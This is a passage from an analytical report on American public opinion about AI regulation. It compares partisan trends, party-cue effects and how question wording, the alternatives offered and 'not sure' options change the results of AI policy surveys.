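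These options are better than a choice between rules and no rules because they include the voluntary approach that the administration has taken. But before choosing between required and voluntary testing, respondents said whether they were concerned about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. They then read that Trump was considering government tests of AI systems before release and had called for some safeguards. AIPI asked its question a month later without this lead-in, and 62% of Republicans wanted review to be required. The 9-point difference may also reflect the word "independent" in the earlier question, since AIPI's version had the government doing the review.

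Another question gave Republican voters two quotations from the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said, "We've got to let the private sector cook," while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised to make sure things stayed safe. Voters preferred Bessent's view by 71% to 12%. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, presented the survey on the group's behalf as evidence of skepticism toward Sacks's approach. However, few people oppose safety, and Bessent didn't say in the quotation what the government would do to ensure it.

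In 2025, more Republicans also disagreed than agreed with Trump about preempting state AI laws. When Congress was considering a 10-year moratorium on such laws that year, Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin*. That November, after Trump had taken up the cause, Demand Progress found that 47% of Republicans still thought states should be able to regulate AI and 41% thought they shouldn't. The surveys worded the question differently, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence that Trump changed minds.

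### Lasting agreement or early polarization

These results could mean that AI safety is an unusual issue on which Americans broadly agree, or that the parties have only started to divide on it, as they have on most issues that become prominent. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 contain evidence for both interpretations.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of all three groups gave that answer, and one Annenberg analyst said that demand for regulation was "not a partisan issue". But the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, about five times the gap on safety standards in AIPI's June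 survey.

Respondents were judging the government's record, which by then was largely Trump's. A Republican who wants safety rules but likes the president has a reason not to say the government has done too little, while Democrats have an extra reason to say so. Annenberg also asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI looks less polarized than those issues mainly because more people, 22% in each party, expected no difference between the candidates.

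Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans of the government as a regulator of AI, a reversal since 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The share doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly also rose among Democrats, from 59% to 65%, and fell among Republicans, from 60% to 53%.

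Democrats' loss of confidence in the government probably doesn't mean they want less regulation. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found in March 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. In both parties, people's trust seems to depend on who would write and enforce the rules.

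Anderson and Bishop also show that the parties' views converged before they began to separate. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a smaller share than among Republicans. By June 2025, the shares were 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, whose share had fallen 9 points since 2023. The similar 2025 figures could therefore be a brief overlap between opposite trends, which would give little reason to expect the agreement to last.

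AIPI's surveys suggest that they have since crossed. Three of its questions produced marked changes in the party gap between January 2025 and June 2026:

| Position | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 48% | 53% | 61% | 52% |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 47% | 48% | 73% | 56% |
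| Temporary ban over standards | 16% | 25% | 26% | 18% |

In the last row, Republicans went from being more likely than Democrats to want a ban to being less likely. The party gaps moved by 14, 18 and 17 points. If each party made up a third of the January sample, the margins of error would be about 11 to 13 points. The Institute also changed the policy descriptions and switched to surveying likely voters, but this should matter less here than in a comparison of national figures, because the gap stays the same if new wording raises support equally in both parties.

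Most of the movement came from Democrats, who grew more cautious. Republicans have so far stayed roughly where they were and have not come to favor deregulation. They became no less concerned about AI, and the share who preferred no regulation to standards was 8% in the first survey and 9% in the second.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), a running survey with results through May 2026, shows more precisely when the change happened. Every day, Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, asks 11 new people from an opt-in panel whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may like powerful new technologies more when their own party is in power.

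If Jones is right, some of the apparent polarization would reverse with the next change of president. Pew's figures fit that explanation well, because in both years confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depended on who ran the government. The explanation is harder to apply to the demand for a ban, since Democrats could want one whoever was president. A Democratic administration with its own AI policy would properly test it.

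Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their opinions of several AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and two years later it was 12 points higher, according to Axios' report on its annual reputation poll with Harris. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Either Republican voters didn't hold this against Anthropic or few of them had heard of the dispute.

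The poll also found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. A Fox News survey ahead of the midterms found a similar difference, with 53% of Republicans holding a favorable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats an unfavorable one. Independents were the most negative, at 64% unfavorable. But many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. Annenberg found that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

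Polls differ on whether either party has an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, while 26% preferred to leave it to the free market. It gave Democrats a "significant advantage" on the issue, but voters in the Fox survey were closely divided over which party would handle it better. If Democrats gain a clear lead, their politicians will have more reason to campaign on AI safety, and Republicans will have more reason to attack their proposals.

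Republican support is also more likely to weaken when rules have a stated drawback. Swartz reports that in March 2025, majorities in every party group preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, when the tradeoff involved the US lead over China, more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, but those in favor may not have been a majority. The difference could come from the mention of China or from a real decline in support. Overall, the evidence points to lasting agreement that developers should face some safety requirements, but growing disagreement over how far the government should go and whether to trust it to regulate AI.

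### Whether voters take cues from party leaders

How long that agreement lasts depends partly on whether voters adopt their leaders' positions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a study of surveys from 2022 and 2023, cites research finding that on polarized issues, people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on arguments about the issue itself.

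A split-ballot experiment could test this for AI. Half the Republicans in a survey, chosen at random, would read that Trump supported mandatory testing, and the other half would read the same proposal without his name. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on safety rules for frontier models. The Americans for Responsible Innovation survey had enough respondents for one. With 375 Republicans in each half, the smallest shift it could have detected was about 7 points, or somewhat more after weighting.

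Comparing existing questions gives some indirect evidence. Robertson reported that in July 2024, 30% of Biden's voters and 31% of Trump's wanted the strictest possible AI rules, while only 5% of Biden's voters and 3% of Trump's wanted to remove all AI rules. Yet 43% of Republicans favored repealing Biden's executive order on AI, 20 points more than among Democrats. Many respondents probably knew little about the order except that it was Biden's. Others may have wanted strict rules but disliked the ones in the order.

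AIPI's June survey contains a similar contrast, mostly among Democrats. When asked about a formal safety review that "some White House officials" were considering, 64% of Democrats supported it. When a later question offered much the same review without mentioning the White House, 76% of the same Democrats chose it. Republican support was 66% on the first question and 64% on the second. The first question asked for support or opposition, while the second offered light-touch oversight as an alternative. But that difference should have affected both parties, and only Democrats gave a noticeably different answer.

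Trump's name may have a comparable effect on Republicans. In the same survey, 49% of them supported working with other countries on shared AI safety standards. A month earlier, 77% of Republican voters told Americans for Responsible Innovation that they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. But that question described Trump forcing China to accept American rules, which may have raised support as much as his name did.

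In the Demand Progress survey, Democrats and Republicans were further apart on preemption of state AI laws after reading that the parties disagreed about it. An early question mentioned neither party, and 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Respondents later read that Republicans wanted to attach preemption to the annual military funding bill and that Democrats objected. This time 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided with the Democrats, which widened the gap from 10 points to 33. A question after that again mentioned neither party and asked whether states should be able to add to a minimum federal standard, and the gap was still 23 points.

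None of this was randomized, and the questions raised different issues. A Republican could support state AI laws and still dislike delaying military funding. The number of respondents also fell from 2,257 at the start of the survey to 1,529 by the last of these questions, and those who remained perhaps had stronger political views. Still, the gap widened much more than one would expect from the change of subject.

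So far, party leaders have given voters few consistent cues on AI. Trump has both welcomed guardrails and denounced regulation, and Republicans such as Florida Governor Ron DeSantis have resisted his attempts to preempt state laws. Democratic leaders have given "almost no directional guidance" on AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026).

State legislatures went through a similar period earlier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties cooperated easily while neither was closely associated with the issue and sponsors could present a bill as a matter for experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, and legislators moved from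 modest measures to stronger ones.

Congress may soon give voters a clearer partisan signal. If Lori Trahan goes ahead with the FRONTIER Act without her Republican partner, Republicans who have told pollsters they favor mandatory standards will be judging a Democratic bill, and Trump may campaign against it.

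## How question wording changes the result

Pollsters can measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of one sample answer different versions of a question. Because the split is random, the halves should hold about the same opinions, so a gap beyond the margin of error comes from the wording. Two separate polls can't show this as clearly because they usually also differ in their dates, respondents and earlier questions.

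### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot experiment in 1941. He asked half his respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same policy as forbidding it, yet 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them, according to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*. A Macmillan textbook quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

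*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) has since reported the same effect in 36 samples from ten countries. But the effect doesn't always appear. In a 1989 American survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) describes a meta-analysis that found the effect on average across many questions, though some showed no effect or the reverse. Readers of AI polls therefore can't correct for a slanted word by subtracting a standard number of points.

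Even words that add no information can change survey answers. In a 1974 experiment reported in their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half their respondents whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and the other half whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. When Silber and colleagues repeated the test in two American samples about forty years later, the combined increase was only 2.8 points. Support was already above 80% in both samples without the extra words, which left less room for it to rise.

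Wording seems to have more effect on people who know less about politics. Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of 16 statements on a Dutch voting advice website, in an experiment with more than 31,000 users. Positive and negative versions of the same statement produced different answers, especially among users with less education and less interest in politics. Evidence is mixed on whether wording has less effect on people with strong opinions. Still, AI policy is new to many Americans. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 35% had heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI programs, so AI questions may well be more sensitive to wording than questions about familiar disputes such as gun control.

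### Loaded terms

Loaded wording lets respondents endorse a judgment without considering the policy. In June 2024, AIPI asked people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI and moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that three-quarters of Democrats and of Republicans chose the careful approach. That option did include a policy, preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. But hardly anyone would call their own preference careless, and many supporters of fast development think it can be careful too.

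A policy's name can have the same effect. When AIPI renamed its "safety mandates" as "regulatory guardrails" in 2026, it replaced a word that emphasizes compulsion with one that suggests protection. The new name may explain part of the 5-point rise in support since 2025. AIPI could have tested this by showing each name to half the sample.

How pollsters describe AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a similar question that April and found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description could make people imagine a hostile machine.

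That may be right, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes and recruited its respondents differently. The two pollsters also asked, in nearly the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found that 55% wanted this, compared with 70% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Since polls can differ by 15 points with almost identical wording, a gap of that size between two differently worded polls is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

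### The alternative on offer

A forced-choice question measures support for one policy compared with another, so support for the same policy can change when the alternative does. The clearest example in AI polling comes from three questions about local data centers in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new data centers vs. data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
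| Data centers with AI guardrails vs. data centers without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails vs. no new data centers | 47% | 38% | 15% |

Voters' support for keeping new data centers out of their community fell from a 57% majority to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The ban was worded the same way in both questions. All respondents apparently answered both, so at least a third of those who first chose the ban (19 of the 57 points) did not choose it when the alternative was regulated data centers.

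The AI Policy Institute's report calls the policy a ban, but respondents saw an option labeled "Do not allow data centers". Rugg's experiment suggests that some people who would choose not to allow data centers might hesitate to "ban" or "forbid" them, which is another reason for caution about the 57%.

The questions also can't show which guardrails changed people's minds. The regulated option covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as worker retraining. A respondent could have chosen it for the retraining alone. The 19-point drop is surprising because most objections to data centers in an August 2026 survey concerned local effects, and none of these rules would make a data center quieter or reduce its electricity use. Perhaps many respondents saw the regulated option as a reasonable compromise between two extremes and didn't consider the details.

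The local ballot measures in November had a similar limitation because voters could only accept or reject each restriction as written. Someone who voted for a ban might have preferred to allow data centers with regulation if the ballot had offered that option.

Support for AIPI's temporary ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative in the same way. It was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards.

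### Arguments before the question

Pollsters often present arguments before asking for an opinion, especially when respondents may know little about the subject. These arguments can help people understand a trade-off but can also push them toward an answer. America's New Majority Project found in 2024 that support for limiting AI development fell 16 points after questions about China.

An earlier question can sway answers to a later one even if it contains no argument. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let communist reporters work in the country. When interviewers first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, the share rose to 73%, apparently because respondents then felt obliged to treat both sides alike. Silber and colleagues note that a large international project later repeated the experiment in 36 samples. The project found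 a statistically significant effect in only 36% of them, but a clear effect when it combined the results.

Two questions in the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey give a rough idea of how much presenting both sides affects answers in AI polls. The first asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies without giving a counterargument, and 68% supported them and 9% opposed them. After respondents also read the case against the rules, 64% supported them and 15% opposed them. The counterargument seems to have had a small effect, but the same people answered both questions, and some may have wanted to look consistent.

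In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in AI development, compared with 58% to 61% across three versions of a YouGov question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause, while one YouGov version told them that more than 1,000 had. Rethink Priorities also mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed, and it attributed its lower figure to this more neutral wording. But one of the YouGov versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, so the statement of opposition may have mattered less than it thought.

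#### A survey built around the arguments

The University of Maryland's 2025 survey measured support for AI rules among 1,202 adults after presenting them with a much longer debate. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the university's Program for Public Consultation, reproduces the questionnaire. Respondents read about a proposal to require government tests for AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. A program that failed would not be approved for general use.

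Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order, and said how convincing each was. CISSM reports that experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against. The most convincing argument against was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. The warning that excessive caution would hurt innovation convinced 60%.

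After all ten arguments, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. This is good evidence that majorities for AI regulation don't depend on hiding its drawbacks from respondents. Since 69% found the argument about political bias convincing, at least 49% must have found it convincing without opposing the tests. They apparently saw a real disadvantage and decided that it didn't outweigh the benefits.

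However, the survey can't show how much the arguments changed opinion because it had no comparison group that answered without reading them. "Convincing" was also an easy standard to meet, since at least 43% of respondents found both the first argument for testing and the first argument against it convincing. Support for the proposal was somewhat weaker than the final vote suggests, since only 70% rated it above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10.

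The Program for Public Consultation also didn't ask about extreme risks in this part of the survey. It told respondents that some experts feared AI could escape human control, described such concerns as "long term or hypothetical", and set them aside until later. The 79% therefore measures support for testing AI that makes decisions about people. Someone who strongly supports that policy could still oppose testing frontier models for their ability to help make biological weapons.

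### The tendency to agree

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, particularly when unsure. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It makes agree-or-disagree questions less reliable than forced-choice questions, which respondents can't answer just by agreeing.

The three agree-or-disagree questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey all drew more support than its questions about government oversight. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that AI smarter than humans should not be built until companies can show they can control it. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions that offered an alternative or asked whether people supported a specific proposal.

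Acquiescence probably explains only part of this difference. An off switch is easier to support than a government review, and the off-switch statement mentioned no cost and didn't explain who would control the switch. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, that the risk was serious and that Congress should address it, so respondents who agreed with only one had no way to say so.

A split-ballot experiment could measure acquiescence directly by giving half the sample the opposite statement. For example, that half could be asked whether they agree that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before showing they can control it. Suppose 82% agreed with the original statement and 30% with its opposite. Those figures add up to 112%, which would imply that at least 12% of people would agree with whichever version they saw.

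The tendency to agree with survey statements doesn't always dominate. In a 1989 New Zealand experiment that Frankovic describes, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. If the tendency to agree had been the main influence, the first figure should have been higher than the second. Respondents may have been reluctant to endorse racist speeches or the strong word "forbid". AIPI's statements contain no comparably harsh language, so respondents would have had little reason to avoid agreeing with them.

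### A question that changed between surveys

Answers to one AIPI question appear to show a large change in Americans' priorities. In January 2025, 52% cared more about keeping AI from America's enemies and 27% cared more about giving developers the freedom to innovate. By June 2026, the split was 71% to 17%, and the gap had grown from 25 to 54 points.

But the AI Policy Institute had changed the first option. In 2025 it was "Keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies". In 2026 the Institute replaced "models" with "technology" and added "and maintaining America's strategic advantage". The wording of the innovation option did not change.

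Adding strategic advantage to the first option gave people a second reason to choose it, one that would appeal to many supporters of fast development. Someone who thinks the country must innovate quickly to stay ahead of China could reasonably have chosen the innovation option in 2025 and the first option in 2026 without changing their mind. This makes the 2026 result even harder to interpret as support for caution, since America could maintain its advantage by restricting AI exports, removing regulations on its own companies, or both.

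The order of the questions changed too. In 2025 this was the second question in the survey, after one about whether people were excited or concerned about AI. In 2026 it followed questions about keeping AI software and hardware from China and Russia and about stopping foreign governments from stealing AI technology, so respondents had just read about the threat that the first option was about preventing. The Institute had also switched to surveying likely voters.

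Other questions about protecting AI from adversaries moved much less:

| Position | January 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping AI from enemies over freedom to innovate | 52% | 71% | +19 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | 64% | 70% | +6 |
| Limits on AI exports to adversaries | 63% | 64% | +1 |

The wording of the last two items also changed, so they are imperfect comparisons. But if the public had really become much more worried about enemies getting American AI, support for cybersecurity requirements and export limits should have risen more. Most of the 19-point increase probably comes from the new wording and the questions asked before it.

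A reader comparing the two sets of toplines could easily see the increase as a trend because the questions look almost the same, though the AI Policy Institute did not present it as one in its June report. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs a monthly survey of AI use, warns that its own wording changes, some as small as replacing "past week" with "past 7 days", may affect comparisons with earlier polls.

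The original question also described innovation as a "freedom", a word that raised support by about 3 to 6 points in the American experiments on free speech. The innovation option still lost by 25 points, which makes the result more persuasive. But the phrase "America's enemies" probably had at least as much emotional force, and few respondents would want to help them.

### What different sponsors ask

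AIPI's questions usually describe risks that rules might prevent. In February 2025, the Cicero Institute, a think tank that warns against overregulation, instead asked 1,170 likely voters whether it should be easier or more difficult for companies to develop AI for several beneficial purposes (*2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll*, 2025).

| Purpose of the AI | Easier | Keep things the same | More difficult | Unsure |
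| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding cures for rare diseases | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Disaster prediction, air safety and government efficiency | 48% | 21% | 11% | 21% |
| Reducing the cost of groceries, utilities and gasoline | 45% | 25% | 9% | 21% |
| Improving national security | 34% | 23% | 17% | 25% |

"Easier" was the most popular answer to all four questions. But the questions described only benefits, and few people would say that curing rare diseases should be harder. They also didn't specify how the government would make development easier. A respondent could have been thinking of research grants or better access to medical data, neither of which would reduce safety rules.

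Just before these questions, 57% of the same voters said they wanted more regulation of AI in general, while 7% wanted less and 15% preferred to keep it the same. At least 7% of voters must therefore have wanted both more AI regulation and easier development of AI for rare diseases, and the true share was probably much higher. The two answers are compatible if people want stricter rules for dangerous uses and fewer obstacles to helpful ones. But the same frontier model can serve both kinds of use, so a government can't always regulate them separately.

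Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* concluded that Americans wanted protection from harm "without stifling progress". This fairly describes the combined results but leaves out how one-sided the general question was. The 57% to 7% result is particularly informative because it doesn't support the sponsor's case against overregulation.

The wording of a question can also make part of the minimal-regulation position seem much more popular. When the Cicero Institute asked who should be accountable when individuals misuse AI to break the law, 58% chose "the individual who committed the crime", 12% chose "the company that developed the technology" and 23% chose both. In AIPI's later survey, only 8% chose a no-regulation policy that placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. These results are compatible, since most people think criminals should answer for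 their crimes but may still want developers to have duties to prevent them.

#### A disputed poll about workers and technology companies

Blue Rose Research, the polling company of the Democratic strategist David Shor, treated AI as an economic issue. Its March 2026 survey of 6,594 people asked which of two priorities was more important for the government in managing AI's growth. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 20% chose incentives for technology companies, and 22% were not sure.

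In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has argued against precautionary rules for AI, called the survey a Democratic messaging document built on false choices. ITIF mainly objected that the question set workers against technology companies, although higher productivity can raise living standards for both.

The complaint is largely justified. The first option offered new jobs and benefits such as health care, and its only stated downside was a limit on company profits. The second allowed companies to profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which would harm ordinary workers, possibly including the respondent, rather than large companies. A government could also both help displaced workers and encourage innovation, perhaps by taxing some of the gains.

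But ITIF made the question look more one-sided than it was. It quoted the second option without the reason for the incentives, which was to let America outcompete the rest of the world in AI. Respondents did read that reason, which is one of the main arguments for supporting the industry, and Gizmodo included it when quoting the same option.

ITIF's charge that the pollster primed respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy is also weak. The finding that 64% thought things in America were rigged for the elite comes from a separate survey in December 2025, three months before the question about workers. Respondents to that survey could also say that things were mostly fair. The language about AI further stacking the deck against Americans appears in the presentation's summary, not in a survey question. The slides don't show the full order of the March questionnaire, so some other form of priming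 is possible.

Two similar-sounding questions on one Blue Rose Research slide produced very different levels of optimism. When asked about AI's future development, 44% of people were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, but when asked about its long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF also accused the pollster of burying the first result, but it appears on the same slide as the more alarming finding that 69% thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Because the two optimism questions gave such different results, the 44% to 41% split is not obviously a better measure of public opinion than the other findings.

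ITIF's criticism of the presentation's political purpose is better supported, because the final results measure how much different videos increase support for Democrats. One example script includes an unsourced claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That is a serious problem for the video, but it would invalidate the earlier survey question only if the same respondents saw the video first, and the slides contain no sign of that. It is unclear whether Blue Rose Research has replied to the criticism.

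Even with perfect wording, the question about workers would be a poor measure of views on extreme risks. Someone could support compensation for lost jobs and still oppose all government safety requirements for AI developers. The result is therefore not evidence of support for mandatory safety standards, even though voters again chose protection over faster innovation.

### Randomized experiments on AI policy

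Few split-ballot experiments on the wording of AI regulation questions appear to have been published. The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples to test several topics in June 2026, and it presents the 59% to 78% range of support for oversight as evidence that most people support oversight under different wordings. But while its toplines mark questions about past votes and party leanings as going to only part of the sample, they don't mark any policy question this way. The eight questions in the range also described different policies, from cooperative testing to mandatory standards. The range can show whether any of these proposals lacked majority support, but it can't isolate the effect of a phrase.

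The closest recent experiment varied the policies rather than the question wording. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed more than 14,000 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare. In a conjoint experiment, they then chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal emphasized either safety or innovation, relied on either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

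The researchers varied the proposals' features at random, so they could estimate how much a safety objective helps a proposal regardless of its other features. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that emphasized safety than one that emphasized innovation. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, so this gap means they chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals.

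The 56% win rate for safety proposals makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was, because some pairs probably contained two proposals with the same objective. If the researchers assigned the objectives independently and equally often, half the pairs would have matched. When both proposals in a pair were about safety, one had to win and the other had to lose, so safety proposals would win 50% of the time in matched pairs. Safety would then have to win about 62% of the remaining pairs to reach 56% overall, the average of 50% and 62%.

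The United States, Britain and Germany had the strongest preference for safety, so the American figure was probably higher than this average. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. These results support the finding from ordinary polls that Americans favor safety, but the lead is smaller than the 50 or 70 points in some of AIPI's questions. This is to be expected when people have to consider several features of a proposal at once.

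The experiment leaves some problems with wording unresolved. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized whether a proposal emphasized safety, but didn't compare "safety" with a less appealing description of the same goal. They also asked about workplaces, policing and warfare instead of catastrophic risks from frontier models. A respondent who wanted safer police software might not want the government to delay a new chatbot.

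Pollsters could test the effect of wording directly and cheaply by adding questions to an existing poll. They could ask half the respondents to choose between mandatory standards and "no regulation", and the other half to choose between the same standards and holding companies liable for actual harm. This would measure how the alternative affects support for the standards. Another experiment could measure the effect of a loaded term by replacing "guardrails" with "government mandates" while keeping the policies the same.

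The sample would have to be larger than in many AI polls, however. If AIPI divided its 1,007 respondents into halves of about 503, and support was near 70%, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be

1.96 × √(1.85 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3/503) ≈ 7.7 points,

where 1.85 accounts for the loss of precision from weighting. A survey of that size could easily detect an effect as large as Rugg's 21 points, but it could miss the 5.9-point effect that Schuman and Presser found when they added "the freedom".

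## What the "not sure" option does to the figures

Between the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 and June 2026 surveys, support for mandatory standards rose from 73% to 78%, and support for no regulation rose from 7% to 8%. Both could rise because the share answering "not sure" fell from 20% to 14%. Whether this counts as a gain for standards depends partly on what people mean by "not sure."

Some people who answer "not sure" have no opinion because they have never thought about the subject. Others see merit in both sides, don't understand the question, or want to finish the survey quickly. Polls count all of them together, though those who see merit in both sides have thought about the policy, and those in a hurry may have firm views that go unrecorded.

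One of the Institute's questions gives a rough idea of how many people are torn or indifferent. In January 2025, the Institute asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI. It offered "totally neutral" as an answer but not "not sure", and 25% chose neutral. In June 2026 it offered both, and 19% chose neutral and 6% chose "not sure", again 25% in total. The policy questions have no neutral answer, so "not sure" is the only option for people in the middle.

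### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. A third of respondents took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item.

Interviewers in those surveys accepted "don't know" but did not offer it. HuffPost reports that in one experiment, Bishop's team gave people the option of saying they hadn't thought much about the issue, and the share with an opinion on the fictitious act fell from 24% to 4%. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as a listed answer, and 15% still took a side.

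*Fictitious issues revisited* concludes that people who answer such questions work out what the question probably means, then answer in line with their party loyalties and current political debates. HuffPost's results fit this. When the question mentioned that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues note that such answers might be valid opinions on something more general, but they expected online respondents, with no interviewer present, to give them mainly because they were making little effort.

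Someone who has never heard of a proposal for a government AI certification board may still choose it because they distrust technology companies or like the word "safety". Their answer reflects a real attitude, but it is weak evidence of what they think of certification boards.

### The case against offering the option

Bishop's results suggest that pollsters should always offer a "not sure" option. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, a 2002 paper by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, challenged that advice with nine experiments in three household surveys. If the option removed only people without real opinions, the remaining answers should have been better, but they weren't. The researchers concluded that the option also lets people with real views avoid the effort of expressing them, which is known as satisficing. Many pollsters stopped offering the option.

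Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by phone. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the option online with 4,810 American adults. All respondents got the same eight policy questions, but only a random half saw "don't know" among the answers. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip any question but did so only 10 times in 19,240.

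The share of people who answered "don't know" varied widely by subject. With the option on the screen, 38.5% chose it on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains taxes, compared with roughly 6% to 13% on the other six questions, which included abortion and the minimum wage. One respondent, who later had to answer the estate tax question without the option, wrote to the researchers that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

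Average support for the eight policies was 67.3% without a "not sure" option and 58.8% with one, and three of the eight lost their majority. But among people who took a side, the balance between supporters and opponents shifted by only 1 point on average, which could be due to chance, and by 3 points at most.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Among most respondents, the option reduced the number of answers without changing their balance, as Krosnick's team would expect. But among the least politically informed, it moved opinion on the estate tax by 10 points. Respondents who had the option were also more confident in the answers they gave. AI policy probably resembles the estate tax more than abortion, since many people have heard little about it. A pollster who omits the option will therefore collect some opinions that people would not otherwise have expressed.

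### How much the share varies in AI polls

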